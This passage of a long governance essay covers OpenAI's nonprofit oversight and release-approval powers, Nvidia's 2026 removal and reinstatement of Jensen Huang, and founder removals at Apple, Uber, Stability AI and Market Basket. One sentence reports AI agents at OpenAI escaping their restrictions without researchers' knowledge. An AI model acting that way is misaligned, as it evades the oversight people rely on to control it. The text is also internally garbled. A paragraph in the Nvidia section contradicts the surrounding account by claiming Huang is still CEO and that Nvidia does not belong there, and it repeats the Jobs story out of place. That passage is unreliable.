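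The Foundation also has far more to lose than the nonprofit had in 2023. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a tax filing that valued the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. Its equity stake of about 26% was worth $140.2 billion, and its rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion. The value has almost certainly risen since.

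If a staff revolt halved the company's value, the Foundation would lose about $70 billion on its equity alone, roughly 1,700 times the $41 million it awarded in grants in 2025. That potential loss lowers *D* in the dismissal rule, the value to the board if the staff leave. A director who argued today, as Toner once did, that destroying OpenAI could serve its mission would also be proposing to destroy most of the Foundation's wealth.

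### Directors who sit on both boards

Taylor chairs both the Foundation and the commercial company, and many of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. This weakens the power of removal, because Foundation directors who disliked a decision by the company's board would often have taken part in it themselves. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit tax law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the undertakings offer better protection than OpenAI's first plan. But she says of directors who sit on both boards that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

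The attorneys general tried to limit the problem. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, although one of the trainers is the chief compliance officer of the company they oversee. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee, currently Kolter, must sit only on the Foundation's board. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive. He owes no duty to the company's shareholders, but he cannot vote on its board.

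In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined him on the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI aligned with human interests. The OpenAI Foundation gave him a seat on its board and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He was one of the four safety specialists the directors considered in 2023, when, by Toner's account, Altman stalled. Altman may have changed his mind since, or he may no longer have been able to prevent the appointment.

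Christiano's appointment also met a Delaware requirement that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, be off the company's board within a year of the reorganisation. California's version requires this of "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair. If "current" means in office in October 2025, appointing Christiano would not have been enough, because a director already serving then had to leave the company's board.

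Christiano's views make it hard to dismiss his appointment to the board as decorative. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they can verify. He is not a full-time overseer, since he remains a senior adviser at a US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he takes no part in evaluations or in matters concerning OpenAI.

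### Who decides on a release

When OpenAI (2024) created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its four members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. On 15 September, the directors gave it wider authority by unanimous written consent. Altman was a director by then, so he must have signed, which means the committee gained its wider powers with his agreement. He has since left the committee.

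Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, a group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or someone designated in his place then makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough to release, and the committee can intervene. Sizov (2026), drawing on a TechCrunch report, describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra.

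The committee's power depends on whether it must approve each release or can only stop one. If it can only stop releases, a model goes out unless the members object and take responsibility for delaying a valuable product. The agreement with California includes both an "effective approval right" over the company's safety actions and a separate authority to halt releases, but it leaves the details of the approval right to a contract between the Foundation and the company.

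Halting a release is the kind of costly reversal Aghion and Tirole describe. It means lost revenue and a public quarrel with the chief executive, so the committee may do it only when the stakes are very high. The committee also depends on assessments by people who work for him, although Kolter and Christiano are better able than most directors to find flaws in those assessments.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks its directors' failed attempt to do so in November 2023. An unused veto can also have some effect, since managers who expect a refusal may delay a model or add safeguards before the committee sees it. Outsiders could not tell such a committee from one that approves everything.

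Critics who follow the undertakings have become more worried. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported early signs that the nonprofit was not supervising the company as closely as the agreements intended and might lack the staff and access to do so. The group acknowledged that much of the relevant information was not public. OpenAI was then facing questions about AI agents that had escaped their restrictions without its researchers' knowledge. Sizov noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents.

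In the table below, "none known" means that neither OpenAI nor the press has made a case public.

| Power | Who holds it | Known use | Known use against Altman's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | The company's board; in 2023, the nonprofit's | November 2023 | Yes, but reversed within five days |
| Appoint the company's directors | OpenAI Foundation | Two directors in July 2026 | None known |
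| Remove the company's directors | OpenAI Foundation | None known | None known |
| Halt a release | Safety and Security Committee | None known | None known |
| Object to a reorganisation | Attorneys general | Reviews completed in 2025 | Probably, since OpenAI dropped the plan it had proposed |

The attorneys general had their greatest influence before they agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. They still have a right to regular meetings and notice of major changes, and they can go to court, but OpenAI no longer needs their assurance for the restructuring.

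### What the verdict in Musk v. Altman left undecided

Musk's lawsuit was another way to remove Altman without the board, because Musk had asked the court to take away Altman's seat as a director. On 18 May 2026, the jury found for OpenAI and its executives because it concluded that Musk had sued too late.

The verdict was about timing, so it does not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, whether Altman had misled his directors or whether they had been right to dismiss him. The jurors did not have to decide whether Toner and Murati had described Altman fairly. The verdict also does not endorse OpenAI's present structure. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, and their agreement with OpenAI preserves each side's rights in other disputes. The trial probably informed later directors more than it constrained Altman, because it put on public record much of the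 evidence that the WilmerHale summary had left out.

### The complaints of 2026 and Brockman's wider role

Three weeks before the trial, The New Yorker published an investigation by Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on memos that Sutskever, Dario Amodei and other employees had compiled, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Farrow and Marantz described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei compiled their memos while still at OpenAI, so although they now run rival companies and have a reason to criticise Altman, that rivalry cannot explain the original complaints.

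TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes a reply in which Altman regretted "being conflict-averse" and "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board". He admitted to poor conduct but not to dishonesty. Aversion to conflict might explain Murati's complaint that he told different people opposite things, but directors would still need straight answers from him.

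Altman kept his job after both the article and the trial. This could mean that the directors examined the complaints and found them old or unconvincing, or that they thought another dismissal too dangerous to consider.

Changes among OpenAI's executives have also affected the board's options. *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* describes how Brockman took over more of the company's daily work as other executives left during 2026, until he controlled all four main divisions. These included the consumer business, sales to companies and the coding product Codex. Altman concentrated on the company's overall direction and its plans to go public.

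This could make Altman easier to replace, since someone else already runs the business day to day. But Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023, and directors would have to assume he might do so again. If he did, the company would lose its chief executive and the head of every main division at once. The board also has fewer other senior executives whom it could appoint as an interim replacement or who know enough to contradict what Altman tells it. OpenAI has had an anonymous whistleblower hotline since 2024, but an anonymous tip is much less useful to directors than a chief scientist willing to speak to them by name.

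### Plans for a public listing

In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed David Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the American bank BNY, to its own board and the company's. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw the appointments as the clearest sign yet that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, possibly as soon as 2027. Both men have run large regulated companies, so they may be harder to rush than the directors of 2023. They also have the background that investors look for, and neither specializes in AI safety.

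Public shareholders could not appoint the company's directors while the Foundation keeps its special shares, so they would show displeasure mainly by selling. Employees could eventually sell their shares on the market, so they would no longer depend on a tender offer that the CEO's dismissal could put in doubt. A dismissal could still sharply cut the value of those shares within minutes, and staff, investors and directors would see the price fall before the board had finished explaining its decision.

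A listing would also make secrecy harder. A listed American company must report a chief executive's departure within four business days, and its prospectus must describe how its board works. Prospective investors would have good reason to ask what the directors know about November 2023 and whether any of it is in writing.

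## Other founders who were removed or resigned, from Apple to Nvidia

OpenAI's board faced investors, staff and Microsoft at once, but boards and investors at other companies have pushed founders out under different conditions. The cases are easiest to compare by who held the votes, who could supply money, whether staff would leave, whether a successor was ready and whether the change lasted.

Most of these departures were not strictly dismissals. Steve Jobs was not Apple's chief executive when he lost his job there in 1985. Travis Kalanick of Uber, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia all resigned. Only the board of Market Basket, a family-owned American grocery chain, dismissed its chief executive outright, and it did so twice.

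### Huang's resignation from Nvidia

Nvidia dominates the market for chips that train and run AI models. Jensen Huang co-founded it and had led it for 33 years when The New York Times reported, on 29 October 2026, that American intelligence had linked him to a former executive at Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, whom some officials suspected of working for China. Hanson (2026), in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*, notes that no public evidence shows that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence.

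Steve Jobs co-founded Apple and chaired its board, but he was not its CEO. In 1985 he clashed with the CEO, John Sculley, and the board sided with Sculley. Jobs lost control of the Macintosh division in May and resigned from Apple in September. Nvidia does not belong in this section, because as far as I know its co-founder Jensen Huang is still CEO.

Nvidia's directors called Jensen Huang's resignation voluntary, but *Jensen Huang Resigns, Nvidia Shares Tumble* (Barmann, 2026) notes that they had reportedly been considering his removal less than a day earlier. If so, the prospect of dismissal was enough to make Huang leave, even though investors were already campaigning to keep him, according to *Nvidia investors rush to keep Jensen despite private disappointment* (Mills, 2026).

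Huang did not have the votes to resist. He was the largest individual shareholder but owned less than 4% of the company and had no supervoting shares, as Quiroz-Gutierrez explained in *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Proxy Rules Set Conditions for Any Jensen Huang Board Nomination* (2026), his stake might have entitled him to nominate directors in the company's voting materials. He would still have needed other shareholders to elect them.

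### Why Nvidia's board looked strong

Nvidia's directors had several advantages that OpenAI's had lacked. Nvidia makes chips rather than AI models. Hanson reports that its revenue reached a record $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about twice as much as a year earlier. The company did not need investors to pay for its next product.

Nvidia also had a capable replacement in Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, who became interim chief executive at once. The board hired a search firm to find a permanent successor and said it had "every confidence" in Kress, according to The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* (2026).

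Even investors who wanted the board to consider Huang's return thought Kress could lead the company temporarily. On 13 November, the heads of two investment firms, Altimeter and Atreides, published a letter urging the directors not to rush into choosing a successor. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that they described Kress in the letter as capable of running the company during the transition and did not demand Huang's immediate reinstatement. The two firms had held about 10.6 million shares in June, less than 0.05% of the company.

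Nvidia's staff were much less united than OpenAI's. Some employees called for Huang's return in internal messages that WIRED saw, as quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026). An online petition drew more than 150,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's. Its organisers counted over 7,500 current employees among the signatories, but nobody could verify the names, according to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia's board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia had about 36,000 employees in early 2025 and has grown since, so even if all those employee signatures were genuine, roughly four fifths of the staff had not signed. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* reports that some employees did not want him back.

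The petition's signers asked for Huang's return but made no threats. No rival had offered to hire Nvidia's engineers as a group, and there was no sign of a mass departure. When an analyst asked about keeping talented staff, Kress said it was "business as usual".

On the morning of 17 November, Huang wrote publicly that he would be honoured to return if the directors thought it best. By that evening the directors had heard from the petitioners, some of the staff and several investors, but the chair, Harvey Jones, told analysts that the board did not intend to reinstate him. Six days later, the board voted unanimously to bring him back.

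### Pressure from the White House

Between the refusal and the reversal, President Trump stepped up his support for Huang. Nvidia's shares also fell, losing nearly 23% in the week of 16 November, according to the Associated Press' *US stocks surge after Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). That week was also one of the worst for the whole American stock market since the 2008 financial crisis.

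When Huang resigned in early November, Trump wrote that only Tim Cook of Apple could replace him. By 16 November he "would not mind" seeing Huang back, and on Sunday the 22nd he spoke to Huang and publicly called for his reinstatement. The board announced the reinstatement the next morning. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said afterwards (Huamani and Madhani, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026). He would not say whether he had called in to the board's meeting, but claimed that he had, in effect, been represented there.

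Nvidia confirmed in its own announcement that the board received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and relied on it to conclude that Huang posed no security risk. Trump's word alone would prove little, because he likes to take credit, but Nvidia's confirmation makes the government's involvement well established. It is much less certain how much that involvement changed the directors' minds.

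Directors who feared that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Nvidia's chief executive could not settle the question themselves, and neither could staff or investors. The administration told the board there was no national security concern, which removed one of the strongest reasons for keeping him out. It could also hurt Nvidia if the directors refused to take him back. Washington decides which chips the company may sell to China, and the Justice Department was running a criminal investigation into Megaspeed over possible breaches of export controls. Nobody has reported an explicit threat, but the directors could have worried about defying the president without one.

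Altman had no known government backing of this kind in 2023. Such backing is a separate source of de facto power because it can protect a chief executive who has few votes and whose staff would stay if he left. It is also unreliable, since Trump had wanted Cook eleven days earlier, and the Democrats, about to take control of Congress, promised to investigate both Huang and the administration. A chief executive who owes the job to a president also has a reason to please that president, whatever the board thinks.

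The fall in the share price might have been enough to get Huang reinstated even without Trump. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nvidia invests in many of the companies that buy its chips, and that some investors feared this support would shrink or collapse without Huang. A chief executive usually gains power because the company depends on outsiders for money, but much of the technology industry had a reason to lobby for Huang because it depended on Nvidia.

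Explanations offered afterwards are somewhat suspect. On 15 November, Dan Ives, a prominent technology analyst, said there was "no chance" of Huang's return. Eight days later he said the directors had known they had "no choice" but to bring him back.

### The board's changing reasons

The directors' reasons for reinstating Huang do not address their original complaint. On 17 November, Jones said that Huang had resigned after disclosing personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. The announcement of 23 November said that the board was satisfied with his candour and ability to lead, and that he posed no security risk. It did not say that he had kept to the code, or that the breach no longer mattered.

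The investigation was also unfinished. If the directors wanted to judge Huang on the facts, they could have left Kress in charge until it ended, as the investors' letter had suggested. One governance expert quoted in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) saw a "lack of courage". A more generous view is that the directors had sought his resignation mainly because they feared a security scandal, and changed their minds when the government told them the risk was small. If so, the explanation Jones had given analysts was incomplete.

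Jones had tried to make the resignation look final by refusing in public. But the board could easily retract his refusal, and Huang's supporters had no reason to give up while the company had no permanent chief executive. This fits the earlier argument that a reversible removal invites pressure.

Nvidia's directors kept more power than OpenAI's did. Jones remained chair, a post Nvidia had created only when Huang left, and the announcement named no departing director. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, confirms that a committee of independent directors would finish the investigation with its own lawyers. The board also set up a committee on national security and export controls, and began looking for a chief compliance officer who would report to a committee of directors. These changes could make Huang easier to supervise, but they do less to make him easier to remove,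 since everyone now knows that the board took him back within two weeks.

### What the 33% jump measured

Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher, at $165.57, on the morning of Huang's return. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) reports that they closed up 31.5%, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value, the largest one-day gain on record for any company. That gain does not necessarily measure Huang's value to Nvidia.

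| Date | Event | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Record high | $239.24 |
| 12 November | Resignation announced | Down over 14% at the open, then down 7% that morning |
| 16–20 November | Board rules out his return; AI shares fall widely | Down nearly 23% |
| 23 November | Reinstatement | Up 33% at the open, up 31.5% at the close |
| 24 November | – | Down almost 6% at the close |
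| 25 November | – | Down over 8% during trading, to about $142 |

In one respect the jump could understate his value. A share price reflects what investors think may happen as well as what has happened. Let *V* be the value of a share with Huang in charge, *W* its value without him, and π the chance that investors gave his return before the announcement. The price beforehand was then:

π*V* + (1 − π)*W*

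The percentages above imply that the shares closed at about $124.50 on Friday 20 November and about $164 on Monday. If investors had thought his return was impossible, *W* was $124.50 and he added 31.5%. If they had given it a 20% chance, *W* was about $115 and he added 43%.

This calculation wrongly assumes that the announcement was the only news that day and concerned only Huang. Nvidia and other chip shares were already recovering before the announcement, as Betz noted in *Stock futures rebound as battered AI, chip stocks rally after sell-off* (2026). Investors also learned from the announcement that the president was satisfied, that the leadership quarrel had ended and that Nvidia's support for its customers would probably continue. They never saw a respected permanent successor, though one might have brought some of the same relief.

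Other companies' shares also rose, with AMD, a competitor, gaining nearly 7% and Micron, which makes memory chips, gaining about 19%. Huang's skill at running Nvidia wouldn't make a competitor more valuable, so part of the rally must have reflected hopes for AI as a whole. Subtracting those gains from Nvidia's leaves about 12 to 25 percentage points. This range is rough, since some of the other shares may have risen because of Huang too.

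If Huang accounted for a 31.5% gain, the shares should have fallen about 24% when he left. They fell just over 14% at the open on the day Nvidia announced his resignation, and the loss had halved by later that morning, as Tangermann reported in *It’s a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (2026). The shares had probably already fallen somewhat when the first reports appeared, and some investors may have expected him to return. But the later fall of nearly 23% implies a price of about $161 on 13 November, after he had left. His reinstatement therefore returned the shares almost exactly to their price ten days earlier, when he was gone. Either investors had been very confident on the 13th that he would return, or much of the fall and recovery had other causes.

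Monday's gain also faded quickly. Investors turned to the political and governance risks of Huang's return, according to Reuters' *Nvidia slips as investors assess risks surrounding Huang’s return as CEO* (2026). The shares lost almost 6% on Tuesday (B.T., *Nvidia falder knap seks procent efter mandagens kursfest*, 2026). They traded at about $142 on Wednesday, having given up more than half of Monday's gain and fallen below their price when he resigned (Tangermann, *Nvidia Stock Has Now Fallen Far Below When Jensen Huang Was First*, 2026). The wider market recovered most of its early losses later that day.

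The jump is good evidence that investors preferred Huang with the president's support to an interim chief executive and no settled plan. It doesn't show how much he would add compared with a good permanent successor. But in Hamdani and Kastiel's theory of superstar chief executives, the market's belief in his value gives him power whether or not it is correct. Directors considering removing him again would now have to expect another very large fall.

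### Removals that held: Apple and Uber

Apple's investors did not see Steve Jobs in 1985 the way Nvidia's investors saw Huang. Jobs chaired Apple's board and ran its Macintosh division, while the chief executive was John Sculley, whom Jobs had helped recruit from PepsiCo. Jobs and Sculley fell out when Macintosh sales were disappointing, and the board backed Sculley. Jobs lost his division in May and resigned as chair in September. He owned about 11% of the shares, far too few to replace the directors.

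Five employees left Apple with Steve Jobs to start a computer company called NeXT. Apple sued over their departure, but the rest of its staff had no comparable place to go. NeXT had no product and did not unveil a computer until 1988. Walter Isaacson's biography *Steve Jobs* (2011) reports that Apple's shares rose almost 7% on the news of Jobs's resignation. Jobs returned only after Apple agreed to buy NeXT in December 1996, and he became interim chief executive the following year.

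Steve Jobs's later success makes Apple's 1985 directors look foolish, but it also shows that talent does not protect a founder unless investors believe in it at the time. The case is weak evidence about dismissing a chief executive, because the board only had to keep the one it had, John Sculley.

Travis Kalanick had more formal power at Uber, the ride-hailing company he co-founded. In June 2017, after months of scandals that included a former engineer's account of sexual harassment, five large investors demanded his resignation. The five held about 40% of the votes, according to The New York Times. Kalanick held about 16%, according to a lawsuit later filed by one of them, the venture capital firm Benchmark. Press reports suggested that he and two early colleagues could have outvoted the investors if they had stayed united. He resigned anyway, saying he wanted to spare Uber another fight.

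Uber was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. It still had several billion in cash, so the investors could not have bankrupted it quickly, but it would need more money and eventually wanted to go public. The people best placed to help it do so and raise money wanted Kalanick out. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, investors wanted the dismissed chief executive back.

More than 1,000 Uber employees signed a petition for Kalanick's return to an operational role, but they were fewer than a tenth of the staff, and many of their colleagues had reason to welcome a change after the harassment scandal. Uber had no chief financial officer or chief operating officer when he left, and a committee of executives ran the company for two months until the board appointed Dara Khosrowshahi. Kalanick still did not return as chief executive, so a board can succeed in replacing a founder without a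 successor in place if investors are patient and most of the staff stay.

Kalanick tried to regain influence. He kept his board seat, and the news site Recode reported that he was telling people he was "Steve Jobs-ing it". In September he used a right he had obtained the year before to appoint two directors without consulting the rest of the board. The board responded by agreeing to abolish supervoting shares as part of a deal in which the Japanese investor SoftBank bought a large stake. This rule change secured his removal as CEO, and his opponents were able to make it because it came with new investment. Kalanick left the board at the end of 2019.

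### A founder with the votes who still left

Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, is the only one of these companies whose main business was developing AI models. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive and as a director in March 2024, although he said his shares still carried a majority of the votes.

Before Mostaque left, Stability was spending far more on computing power and wages than it earned. In 2023 the investment firm Coatue called for his resignation, and its representative left the board. Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion left shortly before Mostaque did, and some later founded a competitor, Black Forest Labs.

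Two executives ran Stability until June 2024, when a group of investors put in new money and Prem Akkaraju, who had run a visual effects company, became chief executive. The investors included Coatue, which had been unwilling to support the company under Mostaque.

Mostaque himself said he resigned to work on decentralised AI, meaning systems that no single company controls, and he soon started another venture. That may have been a real reason, though perhaps not the only one. Either way, his case shows that supervoting shares or a majority stake can stop a board from dismissing a founder but cannot make investors fund the company or researchers stay.

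### Market Basket removed the same man twice

Comparing different companies does not show whether the outcome depended on the person, the business or the circumstances. Market Basket helps separate these factors, because two of its boards dismissed the same chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, eleven years apart, and only the second dismissal held. Demoulas is the grandson of a founder, and a supermarket chain is very different from an AI developer, but his staff revolted in support of him, as Altman's did.

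In 2014, relatives allied with Arthur T.'s cousin and rival, Arthur S. Demoulas, owned 50.5% of the company. The board they controlled dismissed Arthur T. in June and appointed two outsiders to run the business. Employees feared that Arthur S.'s side would take money out of the company or sell it, and that the generous pay and bonuses Arthur T. had championed would end. In July, warehouse workers and drivers stopped delivering food. Shelves emptied, customers boycotted the shops in sympathy, and sales fell by about 90%, according to press reports.

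These employees could ruin the business without an offer from a rival, by refusing to work instead of leaving. Most could not easily have found equally good jobs elsewhere. A stoppage hurts a supermarket quickly because fresh food spoils within days and shoppers can immediately go to another store. A similar stoppage at an AI developer would do less immediate damage, since its existing models could keep running for a while with a small staff.

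The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire helped broker a settlement. In late August, Arthur T. and his three sisters agreed to buy the rival relatives' stake for more than $1.5 billion, and he returned as chief executive. The revolt made the relatives' shares so risky to hold that they preferred to sell, but it did not overrule them as owners. In 2023, nobody could have bought the nonprofit's control of OpenAI in this way.

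After the purchase, Arthur T. owned about 28% of the company. His sisters, who had helped him regain his job, together owned about 60%, which gave them the power to remove him. By 2025 they had fallen out with him over his spending, his resistance to the board's oversight and his plans for his children to succeed him. In May, the directors suspended him, two of his children and several managers. They accused him of planning another work stoppage, which he denied. They dismissed him in September, after mediation failed, and asked a Delaware court to confirm the decision.

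This time there was no general walkout, and the shops stayed open. Demoulas was still out of his job at the end of 2025. Several things had changed:

- The board removed likely organisers before it dismissed him, and took more than three months over the process.
- It promised to keep the bonuses and profit-sharing that employees had feared losing in 2014.
- The owners were his sisters, whom employees had less reason to see as hostile outsiders.
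- Existing managers ran the company, so no unfamiliar chief executive arrived to unite the staff against him or her.

Many employees could also have left in those eleven years, and those who remained may have felt that they had already fought once for the family. Comparing the two episodes therefore can't separate the effects of the board's tactics from the effects of time. The episodes do suggest that a staff revolt depends heavily on what people expect to lose, not only on how much they like their leader.

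### Comparing the cases

| Case | Votes | Money | Staff | Successor | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, Apple, 1985 | He had about 11% | Investors relieved | Five left with him | Sculley already in post | For about 12 years |
| Demoulas, Market Basket, 2014 | Rivals had 50.5% | Sales collapsed | Mass stoppage | Two outsiders | Nine weeks |
| Kalanick, Uber, 2017 | Five investors had about 40% | Investors wanted him out | Under a tenth petitioned | None for two months | Yes |
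| Altman, OpenAI, 2023 | Board controlled its own seats | Investors wanted him back | About 97% signed a threat to leave | Two interim chiefs | Five days |
| Mostaque, Stability AI, 2024 | He claimed a majority | Running short | Key researchers already gone | Two interim chiefs | Yes |
| Demoulas, Market Basket, 2025 | His sisters had about 60% | No crisis | No general walkout | Existing managers | At least to the end of 2025 |
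| Huang, Nvidia, 2026 | He had under 4% | Record revenue, but shares fell | Petition, no mass threat | Experienced interim chief | Eleven days |

Voting power alone predicts these outcomes poorly. Mostaque left despite saying that he had a majority, while Huang came back with less than 4%. Having a successor ready did not decide the outcome either, since Uber's board prevailed without one and Nvidia's gave way although it had Kress. What the main investors or owners wanted is a better predictor, because they did not want the departing leader back in any of the removals that held. Yet Market Basket's controlling owners did not want Arthur T. back in 2014 and had to give in to the staff, so the owners' support for a removal is not always enough to make it last.

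Seven episodes are too few to turn such patterns into rules. Even if each of the first four questions had only two possible answers, there would be 16 combinations, more than twice the number of episodes. The answers also depend on judgement. Someone who already knows that Nvidia's board gave way can easily decide that investors' opposition was overwhelming, and someone who knows that Uber's change held can decide that a petition from 1,000 employees was unimportant.

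The way these cases were selected is a bigger problem. They are well known because the person was famous or the struggle was dramatic. Investors regularly replace the founders of ordinary start-ups, and hardly anyone outside the company notices. Three reversals in seven episodes therefore can't show how often removals fail. The sample also omits boards that wanted to remove a founder but were too afraid to try, which are the cases where the founder had the most power.

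## Where legal control lies at the other AI developers

Companies' governing documents show which boards have the legal power to remove a founder. At some AI developers, the chief executive is a founder who controls the votes, so the directors can dismiss the chief executive only with that person's consent. At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, people other than the founders choose most of the directors, who could in principle dismiss a founder even if the company depends on that person.

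### Founders who hold the votes

SpaceX gives its founder, Elon Musk, the most protection, because nobody can remove him without his own votes. A director who lost confidence in him could only try to persuade him or resign. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, which put the Grok models under the same control. xAI had been a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, so the legal form is a weak safeguard where a founder can drop it.

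Meta's directors have the usual right to dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive. But according to the company's 2025 proxy statement, he held about 61% of the votes with roughly 14% of the shares. As long as the supervoting shares carry a majority of the votes, Meta's shareholders can act by written consent, without a meeting. Zuckerberg could therefore replace the directors on the day he learned they planned to dismiss him.

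Thinking Machines Lab, the company that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, is private and publishes much less. The Information reported in 2025 that Murati's vote on the board outweighed those of all the other directors combined. The founding team also reportedly held shares with 100 times the normal votes and had agreed to let her vote them. Delaware law allows a charter to give one director more votes than the others. Such a vote protects a founder faster than supervoting shares do, because Murati could outvote hostile directors at a meeting without first having to replace them.

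Alphabet, the owner of Google and Google DeepMind, is different because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, no longer run it. Together they held just over half of the votes in 2025, though neither had a majority alone. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has no comparable block of votes. If Page and Brin wanted him to leave and the directors refused, the two founders could elect new directors.

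| Company | Who controls the shareholder vote | Who could dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, with 79% to 85% by press estimates | Only Musk, through his Class B shares |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 61% in 2025 | The board, but Zuckerberg could replace it first |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Murati, by press reports from 2025 | The board, but Murati could reportedly outvote it |
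| Alphabet | Page and Brin, with just over half in 2025 | The board, which Page and Brin could replace |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% | The board, most of which a trust elects |

Founders who control the votes can still lose employees. By February 2026, about half of xAI's twelve founders had left. Thinking Machines Lab lost one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, to Meta in October 2025, and two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI three months later. These departures may have hurt both companies, but they did not endanger Musk's or Murati's job, because no independent board had to decide whether keeping the founder was worth losing the staff. Emad Mostaque's resignation from Stability AI suggests that founders with voting control leave only when the money or the staff run out and they choose to resign.

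### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The offering closed with the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). The buyers received very little say in running the company, because Anthropic has five classes of shares:

- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to the Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of three of the seven directors.
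- **Class T** is a single share that belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses it to elect and remove the other four directors.
- **Class E** gives employees other than the co-founders a vote on a few specified matters.
- **Class N**, held mainly by business partners such as Amazon and Google, has no votes except where the law requires them.
- **Class A**, which the public can buy, has one vote per share, but all Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the general vote.

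*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the founders' Class F share was meant to help protect them from outside shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company. With ordinary supervoting shares, the founders would lose their majority if their combined stake became too small. But new share sales cannot dilute the Class F share, and each founder keeps a say over it even after giving away 98% of their shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

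A majority of the founders in the LLC must agree on how to vote the Class F share, so Amodei does not control it by himself. If they cannot agree, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The LLC has seven members, so Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, need two allies. They would need fewer if founders left. If only three remained, the siblings would be a majority and could direct 50.1% of the votes on their own. The share lapses only after the LLC has had fewer than three of the founders for 90 days.

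The LLC's members include Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not a member (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

### Who chooses the trustees

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the Trust's original design, under which it would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The Trust is a "purpose trust", which means its trustees must serve a stated purpose instead of a named group of beneficiaries.

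Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted the trustees to have no financial interest in it, so that they could weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. A trustee would therefore lose no money if dismissing the chief executive halved the share price. OpenAI's outside directors were in a similar position in 2023, but they had to dismiss the chief executive and withstand the reaction themselves, whereas Anthropic's trustees can leave both to the directors they elect.

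The Trust has five seats, and its trustees elect their own successors for one-year terms. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. In October 2026, one seat was vacant, and the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month.

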